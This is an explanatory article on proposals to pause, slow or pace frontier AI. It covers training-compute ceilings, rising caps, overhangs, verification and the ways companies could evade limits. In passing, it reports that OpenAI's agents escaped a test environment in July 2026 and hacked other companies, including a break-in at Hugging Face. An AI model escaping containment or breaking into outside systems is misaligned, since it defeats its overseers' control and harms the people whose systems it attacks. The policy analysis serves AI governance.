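# Ways to pause or slow frontier AI development: what each proposal would restrict, who would carry it out, and how it could be evaded

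## What can be restricted in order to slow frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that a company uses only internally. A handful of American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, build most of them, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Since 2023, researchers, company employees and politicians have proposed many ways to slow or pause this work. The proposals differ mostly in what they would restrict. Some would cap the size of a training run or the supply of chips. Others would instead limit how much computing a company may use for research, or what it may release. What each proposal would stop depends on how companies build a frontier model and why each model is better than the last.

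### How companies build a frontier model

Frontier AI development depends on specialised chips. A few firms design and manufacture nearly all of the world's AI chips, and developers house them in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Analysts commonly measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match its performance. *Compute* means both this hardware and the work it does. The unit of that work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, while total FLOP measures the size of a job.

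Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data, piece by piece. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, could do this in about five weeks.

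In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program. A grader scores each attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running a model without adjusting it is called inference, and reinforcement learning needs a great deal of it because the model has to run to produce every attempt. This computing can therefore be counted as either training or inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) counts it as internal inference, along with evaluations and the coding agents that a company's own staff use.

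An AI company's engineers often use a new model to write code, produce training data and run experiments before the public has access to it. After release, the company also runs the model for customers through an app or a programming interface, which is called external inference. Some developers publish the model's parameters (an "open-weight" release), after which anyone with enough hardware can run it.

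All of these activities use the same machines. Larsen and Dean give a sample disclosure in which research on capabilities takes 64% of a company's compute, serving customers 19%, other research 4%, and classifiers that watch for misuse another 4%, while 7% sits idle. Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), estimates that the final training run, which produces the finished model, takes about 10% of all research and development compute. That figure is based on an estimate for one laboratory in one year, plus some evidence from smaller Chinese companies. If it is roughly right, a rule that covers only final runs would leave most research compute unrestricted.

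### What makes each model better than the last

AI has improved most obviously because training runs have grown larger. Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, credits a massive growth in compute with driving AI progress since 2020. Developers have also found better data and methods, which give the same capability for less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives an estimate that this algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take under 3 × 10^25 in a year and about 8 × 10^24 in two. The paper also models algorithmic progress as dependent on research compute, so in its model a limit on research compute slows the discovery of new methods as well as the training of new models.

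The remaining input is labour, which was nearly all human until recently. AI systems now do a growing share of the research and engineering behind new AI systems (AI R&D automation). The Noahpinion blog post *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* divides the necessary skills into software engineering and "research taste", roughly the judgement of which experiments are worth running. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In the earlier forecasting models that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes, research input depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, the compute for experiments and the compute for the automation itself. Because automated labour runs on chips, a regulator could in principle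 meter the compute it uses, but could not meter human researchers' ideas.

Larsen and Dean argue that a measure slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as training compute, experiment compute or labour, or imposes a safeguard that makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. Their example of a safeguard is avoiding "neuralese", reasoning that a model carries out in internal numbers instead of readable text. Requiring a company to report how it divides its compute does not slow development by itself, and Larsen and Dean propose this requirement as a way to check other limits. A tax on all use of AI is harder to classify. It does not restrict training directly, but Calero points out that it cuts revenue, and revenue attracts the investment that pays for research.

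A measure that passes the test can still lose its effectiveness over time, because one input can make up for another. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor or prevent than access to compute. As methods improve, any compute that escapes a restriction becomes more potent. Carlsmith still considers compute an important source of leverage, because frontier research, training and inference all need so much of it and it comes from a very specific supply chain.

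### Pause, slowdown and pacing

A pause stops an activity temporarily, while a slowdown lets it continue at a lower speed. Calero treats the two as points on one scale of braking intensity. The newer term is *pacing*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. That definition is broad enough to include a complete halt, and the group's simplest option is a temporary pause on all improvement of frontier models, including internal ones. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, uses the word more narrowly, contrasting it with a pause, but then says that no one knows what pacing means in practice. The Institute for Progress also calls the term vague in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

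The meaning of "pause" has also shifted. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Over 30,000 people signed it, according to the reference page *Pause Advocacy*. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 employee signatures by the end of the first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab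 Employee Open Letter*, thought that this limited request, and the word "pacing" instead of "pause", let people sign even if they doubted that it was time to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meanwhile used "pause" for a company's own emergency stop. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that July and hacked at least two other companies, he said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei, who had signed the July letter, wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his three-step plan, it means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about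 the dangers.

### Five questions to ask of any proposal

Supporting "a pause" or "pacing" thus commits a person to very little until the details are specified, and two published taxonomies help to specify them. The AI Futures Project sorts proposals by target, incentive mechanism, authority, auditor and auditor access, and separately discusses when to start. Calero uses a grid of four layers (deployment, training, AI R&D and compute infrastructure) and three levers (caps, taxes and regulation), and separately discusses triggers. Together they give five questions to ask about a proposal: what does it limit, in what form, on whose authority, who checks and with what access, and what starts and ends it?

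Calero's four layers are all places where companies build or use compute. Calero leaves out chip factories and the machines that equip them, arguing that restricting them would do overwhelming collateral damage. The AI Futures Project has a longer list, which includes compute supply, the shares of compute that go to research, safety work or customers, scores on capability tests, the results of risk assessments, the use of AI in AI research, public releases and the number of human researchers. It also includes requiring companies to publish all their research, which would reduce their incentive to do it because each would pay for discoveries that its competitors could use for free.

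The form of a limit matters as much as its target. An absolute ceiling sets a fixed number, such as 10^27 FLOP for any training run, while a rising cap increases that number over time. A share sets a proportion, as in the AI Futures Project's suggestion that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers. A tax sets a price and lets companies decide how much to buy. A rule can also require companies to get permission before doing something, or prohibit it. An October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

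The AI Futures Project separates percentage limits from absolute ones, whereas Calero speaks only of caps. The distinction matters because a company that doubles its stock of chips can do twice as much research under a percentage limit, while an absolute limit stays the same. Calero groups licensing, liability, prohibitions and disclosure duties together as regulation, but concedes that this category overlaps with the others, since liability can work like a tax and a strict licence can work like a cap on training. Calero also argues that caps suit harms that jump at some threshold, such as a catastrophe, and that taxes suit harms that grow smoothly, such as job losses. The AI Futures Project concentrates on existential risk and offers no rule for choosing between restrictions.

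The group assumes that the US federal government would enforce these measures, though it thinks state governments or an agreement among companies might be enough for some of them. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. An international agreement would reach further but take longer to make. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted alone, China would need about a year to catch up, so a purely domestic limit would delay frontier AI by roughly a year at most unless China also slowed down.

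The two schemes differ most on checking. Calero discusses enforcement but leaves it out of the grid, whereas two of the AI Futures Project's five headings concern the auditor. Possible auditors include a government agency, certified private auditors like those who inspect ships, staff of rival companies, whistleblowers and AI systems. They could be limited to published information, receive answers to set questions, see company systems as an employee does, or work inside the company. The most intrusive option is to measure the use of compute directly with devices on the data centre's network. Such access is meant to counter an evasion that threatens almost any limit on inputs. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can do the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Calero raises a related evasion,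 in which a company labels its research as inference.

A limit also needs a beginning and an end. The 2023 letter set both by the calendar. The AI Futures Project would start aggressive pacing at the latest around "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Calero suggests watching several indicators, such as the productivity gains from AI in research and the percentage of compute used for internal research, and possibly linking them to automatic circuit-breakers. For the end, Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which simply halts progress, from "green-lighting", in which some body approves further steps once they are safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to arrange between countries because joint safety evaluations may expose each side's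 algorithms. But if a halt has no process for approving the next step, politics or a preset date will determine when it ends. Ending a halt is also risky because chips and methods usually keep improving during it. Calero calls this unused potential an overhang, and expects a short pause to end in a burst of unusually fast progress as companies put it to use.

The main kinds of proposal, with the input that each would reduce:

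| Kind of proposal | What it limits | Form | Input it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ceiling | Compute in any one training run | Fixed number of FLOP | Training compute |
| Growth cap | Compute | Number that rises on a schedule or on conditions | Mainly training compute |
| Chip and data-centre limits | Supply of hardware | Ceiling or prohibition | All compute |
| Compute allocation rules | How a company divides its compute | Minimum or maximum share | Experiment and training compute |
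| Limits on AI in AI research | Age or capability of the models that may assist | Time lag, ceiling or prohibition | Automated labour |
| Capability limit | Results on capability tests | Fixed or rising ceiling | Whatever the developer cuts in order to comply |
| Release freeze | Public release of new models | Temporary prohibition | None directly; it may reduce revenue |
| Licensing | Training or release without approval | Permission | Depends on the conditions of the licence |
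| Taxes and liability | Activities that carry a cost to others | Price | Compute that no longer pays for itself |
| Superintelligence ban | Development of superintelligence | Prohibition | All inputs directed at that goal |

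## What would a ban on training above a fixed amount of compute stop?

A training ceiling prohibits anyone from using more than a fixed number of FLOP to train a model. It applies to each training run separately and does not limit how many chips a company owns or how many smaller runs it carries out. Some existing laws also contain compute thresholds. The European Union's is 10^25 FLOP, and training a model above it is allowed but triggers legal duties.

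Published ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares proposals, lists a ceiling of 10^25 in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), and 10^27 in one plan by Miotti and another by Aguirre.

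### Counting the compute in a run

As a formula, the rule of thumb for pretraining is:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens therefore takes (6 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^12), or about 10^24 FLOP. An inspector could check this figure by multiplying the number of chips, their sustained speed and the length of the run. A thousand H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would need 29 days to do 10^24 FLOP.

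For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, the formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active at a time. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues cite, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25.

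A compute limit also has to account for numerical precision, because recent chips can process 8-bit numbers at least twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The draft treaty counts the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not reduce its count by switching formats.

Compute is harder to count in the later stages of training. The treaty's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, but leaves open how to count the attempts that the model generates during it. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates ten attempts for every one it trains on, generation takes about 20 FLOP per parameter for every six used for training, so counting generation makes the total more than four times as large.

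Synthetic data, which one model writes for another to learn from, raises the same problem. If a model with a trillion active parameters wrote all 1.67 trillion tokens in the example above, it would use about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, over three times as much as the training run.

In distillation, a small model is trained to imitate a larger one's output, so it benefits from the compute used to train the larger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning by Pistillo and Villalobos that distillation and the reuse of models can produce comparable capabilities with substantially less compute, possibly below a threshold. A regulator could add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total, but then even a tiny run would exceed the ceiling if its data came from an old frontier model.

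Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. The draft treaty sets a separate, stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for such post-training. This limit also covers any further training of models that predate the treaty.

### MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP

Under the draft treaty, no one could use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would first have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying capabilities or behaviour. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. The technical body could also make exceptions, even above 10^24, for uses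 such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps these thresholds.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they point out that no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. No one knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, either. They therefore chose a ceiling below the amount of compute they expected to be dangerous with mid-2025 methods, which leaves some margin in case methods improve.

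The reasons for the 10^22 level have more to do with hardware. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross that level by accident. The same chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a prohibited run would be impractically slow on a cluster small enough to escape the treaty's monitoring.

Several models that were near the frontier in 2025 are just above the ceiling, including DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). By the middle of that year, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models, partly because many are open-weight and governments could not realistically recall them. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit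 below current practice. The treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The ban would immediately stop a leading AI company from training a larger successor to its best model, and the company could fine-tune that model only within the limit of 10^23 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in five weeks, would reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

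In the same five weeks, however, its chips could complete about 120 runs just below the ceiling, which leaves a lot of room for testing new methods. MIRI's treaty would require approval for each of those runs, but a ceiling alone would not. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concludes that even a compute limit below what companies commonly use will not pause AI development, because data and algorithms will continue to improve.

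### How long a fixed ceiling lasts

If the same capability takes less compute every year, a fixed ceiling permits more capable models every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale in order to compare models from different years. Their estimate of the gain in efficiency is about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in *t* years will achieve what 10^24 × 6^*t* achieves today. It will match today's 10^26 run when 6^*t* = 100, which gives

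*t* = ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

Estimates of the annual gain range from threefold to sixtyfold, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. The result depends heavily on which is right:

| Annual gain in efficiency | Time until a 10^24 run matches today's 10^26 run | Ceiling needed in two years to keep capability at today's 10^24 level |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
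| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP |

Progress under a ceiling might be slower than these rates suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that bring little benefit in small training runs but much more in large ones. A ceiling would keep developers from using such innovations at the scale where they help most.

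Patel and Han (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 in runs of at most 10^19 FLOP. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better models improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. But 10^19 FLOP is a hundred thousand times smaller than MIRI's ceiling, and companies also have unpublished methods and data.

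A ceiling might also slow AI research, because some innovations require training large models, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025).

Other evidence suggests that a fixed ceiling would lose its effect sooner. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws on an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It concludes that the company's progress has probably already reached twice its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, sixfold a year would become 36-fold, and the 2.6 years would shrink to 1.3. A single advance could also make a ceiling obsolete with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor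 of 7.2 on its own, or about two years of ordinary progress.

Governments could respond by lowering the ceiling, but only up to a point. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, holding capability at today's 10^24 level would mean cutting the ceiling to 10^22 after the same 2.6 years. Sixteen H100s can do that much training in a week. The ceiling would then restrict training on clusters that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, and if the trend continued it would eventually reach consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

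The alternative is to slow the improvement in methods, so the treaty also restricts research. Barnett, who co-wrote it, thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. The restrictions would have to cover data as well as algorithms, because data accounted for most of the gain in Patel and Han's experiment.

### Anthropic's figures for its own models

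On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, as *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports. Many had used considerably less, and some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

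Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Vladimir Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but has since lowered that figure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's guess of about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos, a larger model. That guess could still be right, because Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its models. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, probably did exceed 10^26 FLOP.

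A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would therefore have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026, and so would a ceiling of 10^26. The 10^27 ceiling might affect only the very largest runs, such as one that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027, which Nesov guesses will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^24 would probably still prohibit those models, but the disclosure affects how long it would keep developers from matching them. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a 10^24 run could match a frontier model after 1.9 years if that model needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP today, or after 3.2 years if it needs 3 × 10^26.

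backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, because small unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than their designers assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still take 10^26.

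Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone may miss some highly capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that reliance on this threshold had left the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOPs for regulating large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so a government that based a ceiling on public estimates could set it several times too high or too low.

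### The case for counting compute anyway

Supporters of compute limits know that compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues call it a pragmatic, indirect proxy, but defend it because it is quantifiable, objective and essential for training frontier models. A regulator can also apply a compute limit before a model exists. Tests for dangerous capabilities come later and can detect only the dangers that someone thought to test for.

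Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that new methods would soon make any fixed compute ceiling obsolete, and suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best, the panel would adjust the ceiling. This makes the ceiling partly dependent on the tests it was supposed to replace, though an imprecise test does less harm when it only helps set the ceiling than when it decides whether a particular model is safe. They still want a substantial safety margin.

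*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a stronger critic, Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) takes a middle position and proposes using compute as a first filter to pick out models for further scrutiny. Anthropic's figures support that narrower use better than they support a ban at 10^26 or 10^27. They are a weaker argument against a ceiling as low as MIRI's, which does not depend on knowing exactly where the frontier is. However, such a low ceiling would also prohibit many models that are probably harmless.

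### Loopholes

A developer could split one large effort into several runs that each stay below the ceiling, for example by training the same model repeatedly. A ban could address this by counting all the compute that has gone into a model. The draft treaty's limit of 10^23 applies to "post-training runs", so it would have to specify that successive runs on one model count together. Its inspectors would see the larger runs, since any run above 10^22 needs their approval. A run spread over many small clusters would be harder to notice, and would be a problem for chip monitoring.

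Developers could also shift effort to activities the rule leaves out. If generating synthetic data did not count, a company could spend most of its compute making an excellent dataset, then do a modest training run on it. Old frontier models would make this easier, because the treaty lets people keep using them and they could generate the data. A strict accounting rule would prevent much of this, but inspectors would then have to trace where a dataset came from, which is much harder than checking how long a cluster ran.

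Finally, a developer could train a smaller model and use more compute for inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The general effect is real. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that letting agents use more compute during tests changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

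A training ceiling doesn't directly limit the compute used to run a model. Barnett notes that if dangerous capabilities required a very large amount of inference, they might be feasible only on big clusters that governments already monitored. Models that are dangerous without that much inference are a bigger problem, because a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A ceiling therefore has to take effect before anyone trains such a model.

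### Who would have to legislate

A treaty like MIRI's would require each country to ban the runs within its own borders. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a law and a federal department write the detailed rules. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States implemented through a 1998 act and Commerce Department regulations. China would need its own legislation.

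The lower the ceiling, the more countries would need to adopt it. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy a hundred thousand H100s for more than nine months, and only a few countries have the hardware for that. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs a thousand H100s for a month, so a ceiling at that level would require a law in nearly every country with a sizeable data centre. The United States could impose a ceiling on its own companies without waiting for other countries, but Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

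The law would also have to let someone change the ceiling quickly. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a ceiling meant to hold capability constant has to halve about every five months, much faster than most legislatures work. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold without full parliamentary approval, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note. In MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body could change the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the change would need the consent of both the United States and China. If either refused, the old ceiling would return, and developers could train more capable models under it each year.

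## Is a limit that rises over time better than a fixed one?

A growth cap rises on a schedule, for example by doubling every year, or only when developers meet some condition. Supporters prefer it to a fixed ceiling because they expect capability to advance slowly enough for people to study it and to jump less when the limit ends. The size of both benefits depends on which compute the cap counts and how fast methods improve while it is in force.

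### Runs, data centres, companies and countries

A cluster of 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. If a cap is set at that level and applies only to single runs, the cluster's owner can complete twelve such runs a year.

A cap on a data centre's computing speed still lets a developer complete a very large training run by taking longer. Inspectors can check the cap by counting chips, without knowing what the chips are being used for. But they have to treat linked data centres as one, or a developer could get around the cap by splitting a run across several sites.

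A cap on a company's total compute also covers its experiments. With a yearly allowance of 10^26 FLOP for training and research, a company would have to choose between one run of that size and a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP. Calero favours a yearly cap on each company's research and development compute, backed by a cap on single runs to prevent any company from putting its whole allowance into one model. Companies might split themselves up to get several allowances, so the regulator would have to count related entities as one company. Calero concedes that the cap would hold back only the leaders, letting their followers catch up.

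A cap on a country's total compute would cover companies that do not exist yet, and it suits a treaty, but someone has to divide it among companies. Governments could let companies trade permits, as some do for carbon emissions. Calero doubts that this would work well for AI, because a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, while a FLOP used for frontier research does not do the same harm as one used at a startup.

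The broader caps would also slow the development of better methods if that depends on compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models growth in the time horizon (the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete) as proportional to growth in compute, so in the model, halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon. However, the model rules out explosive progress through software alone, which is one of the main things that supporters of a slowdown want to prevent.

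### Aguirre's two caps

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes two hard limits: the total compute behind any AI output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with roughly a thousand H100s, so the speed cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s working on one system. A cluster running at that speed would reach the total compute cap in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. Developers would have to report any model that exceeded a hundredth of either cap.

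Aguirre's way of counting compute closes some loopholes in a simple training ceiling. The essay's appendixes define training compute as every computation that could have changed the result, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any larger model that supplied synthetic data. The count stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input. Discarded trial models do not count, so a company could still run as many experiments as it liked. The speed cap covers inference, which a training ceiling does not restrict. It applies to the compute used for each new output divided by the time since the last one, so unrelated conversations in the same data centre would presumably count separately.

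Both numbers are starting points. An international agency could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if it judged that safe, for example once developers could prove their systems safe. Aguirre's proposal sets no schedule for these changes.

The agency would probably have needed to lower the training cap already. When Aguirre published the essay in February 2025, no one had used as much as 10^27 FLOP to train a model. If methods have improved sixfold a year since then, the cap would have to be about 4 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026 to allow only the capability that a 10^27 FLOP run would have had in early 2025. Aguirre cited a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and wrote that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the same held for the most capable systems. Faster hardware causes a similar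 problem, because a fixed speed threshold applies to smaller and smaller clusters. Aguirre estimated that about a hundred of Nvidia's newest chips would reach the reporting threshold that took a thousand H100s.

### What an overhang is

Under any of these limits, companies may be able to do more than the rule allows. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, defines an overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. If a company is allowed to use 10^26 FLOP to train a system but could use 10^28, its overhang in training compute is two orders of magnitude.

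An overhang produces a burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if the companies can then catch up with where they would have been. A limit could end suddenly in many ways. It could expire, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it out of fear of a foreign rival.

It is less clear whether companies can fully catch up. AI Impacts contrasts two simple models. In one, companies return to the path they would have followed without the limit. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, and the whole delay is permanent. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A company held under a limit for three years misses some of what it would have learned from large runs about how to do the next ones. It also misses some of the revenue, staff and data that better models would have brought in to help build their successors.

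The overhang may also grow more slowly the longer a limit lasts. Calero notes that much hardware progress comes from producing chips in volume. If a long limit reduces demand for them, chips will improve more slowly. A six-month pause is too short to have this effect, so nearly all the potential that builds up during it would remain at the end.

Even an overhang that nobody releases makes the limit harder to enforce. As chips and methods improve, exceeding the limit gets cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and each would gain more from doing so. A government might eventually have to either relax the limit or restrict chip factories and published research.

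### A worked example

Suppose the stock of AI chips triples every year, the largest training run companies could do grows at the same rate, and better methods make each FLOP six times as productive every year. A government caps training runs at the size of today's largest and lifts the cap after three years. Companies can then use 3^3 = 27 times as much compute in a run, and each FLOP is 6^3 = 216 times as productive as it is today. The largest run would then be equivalent to one using 5,832 times the compute of today's largest run with today's methods.

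Most of this increase would come before the ceiling ends, because companies can use better methods under a ceiling and would already have had the 216-fold gain. Only the remaining factor of 27 would come suddenly. Without a limit, the two trends together would multiply effective compute by 18 each year, so a factor of 27 is about 14 months of progress. Those 14 months are also the whole delay from three years of the ceiling, and companies would cancel it if they caught up fully.

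Other limits divide the same growth differently:

| Limit, kept for three years | Largest run allowed at the end | What it is worth with today's methods | Increase in run size if the limit is lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 times today's | 5,832 times today's | None |
| Cap that doubles yearly | 8 times | 1,728 times | 3.4-fold |
| Fixed ceiling | Same as today's | 216 times | 27-fold |
| Cap that falls sixfold yearly | 1/216 of today's | Same as today's | 5,832-fold |

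The doubling cap leaves a much smaller overhang than the fixed ceiling, but it slows progress only a little. Effective compute grows 12-fold a year instead of 18-fold, which is 14% fewer doublings. The fixed ceiling reduces doublings by 38%. To keep capability constant, a cap would have to fall as fast as methods improve, and it would then leave the largest overhang.

A government could also start with a fixed cap and then raise it gradually. If the cap tripled every year from the fourth year on, progress would return to its normal speed, but companies would still have 27 times as much compute as they could use in one training run. To close that gap in three years, the cap would have to rise ninefold a year. Progress would then be faster than if there had never been a cap, but less abrupt than if the cap had ended all at once.

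Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and gives its own estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, with later stages of training included. In the example, a fixed ceiling would halve the rate of doubling if methods improved threefold a year, but would cut it by only about a fifth if they improved sixtyfold.

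The compute of the largest training systems has recently grown about 14-fold every two years, or 3.7-fold a year, mostly because of higher spending. If budgets stayed constant, cheaper computing would add only about 2.2-fold every two years, so available compute would grow roughly threefold during three years under a ceiling, instead of 27-fold. Epoch AI expects growth to slow in any case, because larger investments have longer lead times, such as the four or five years it takes to build a new chip factory.

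### The case for each

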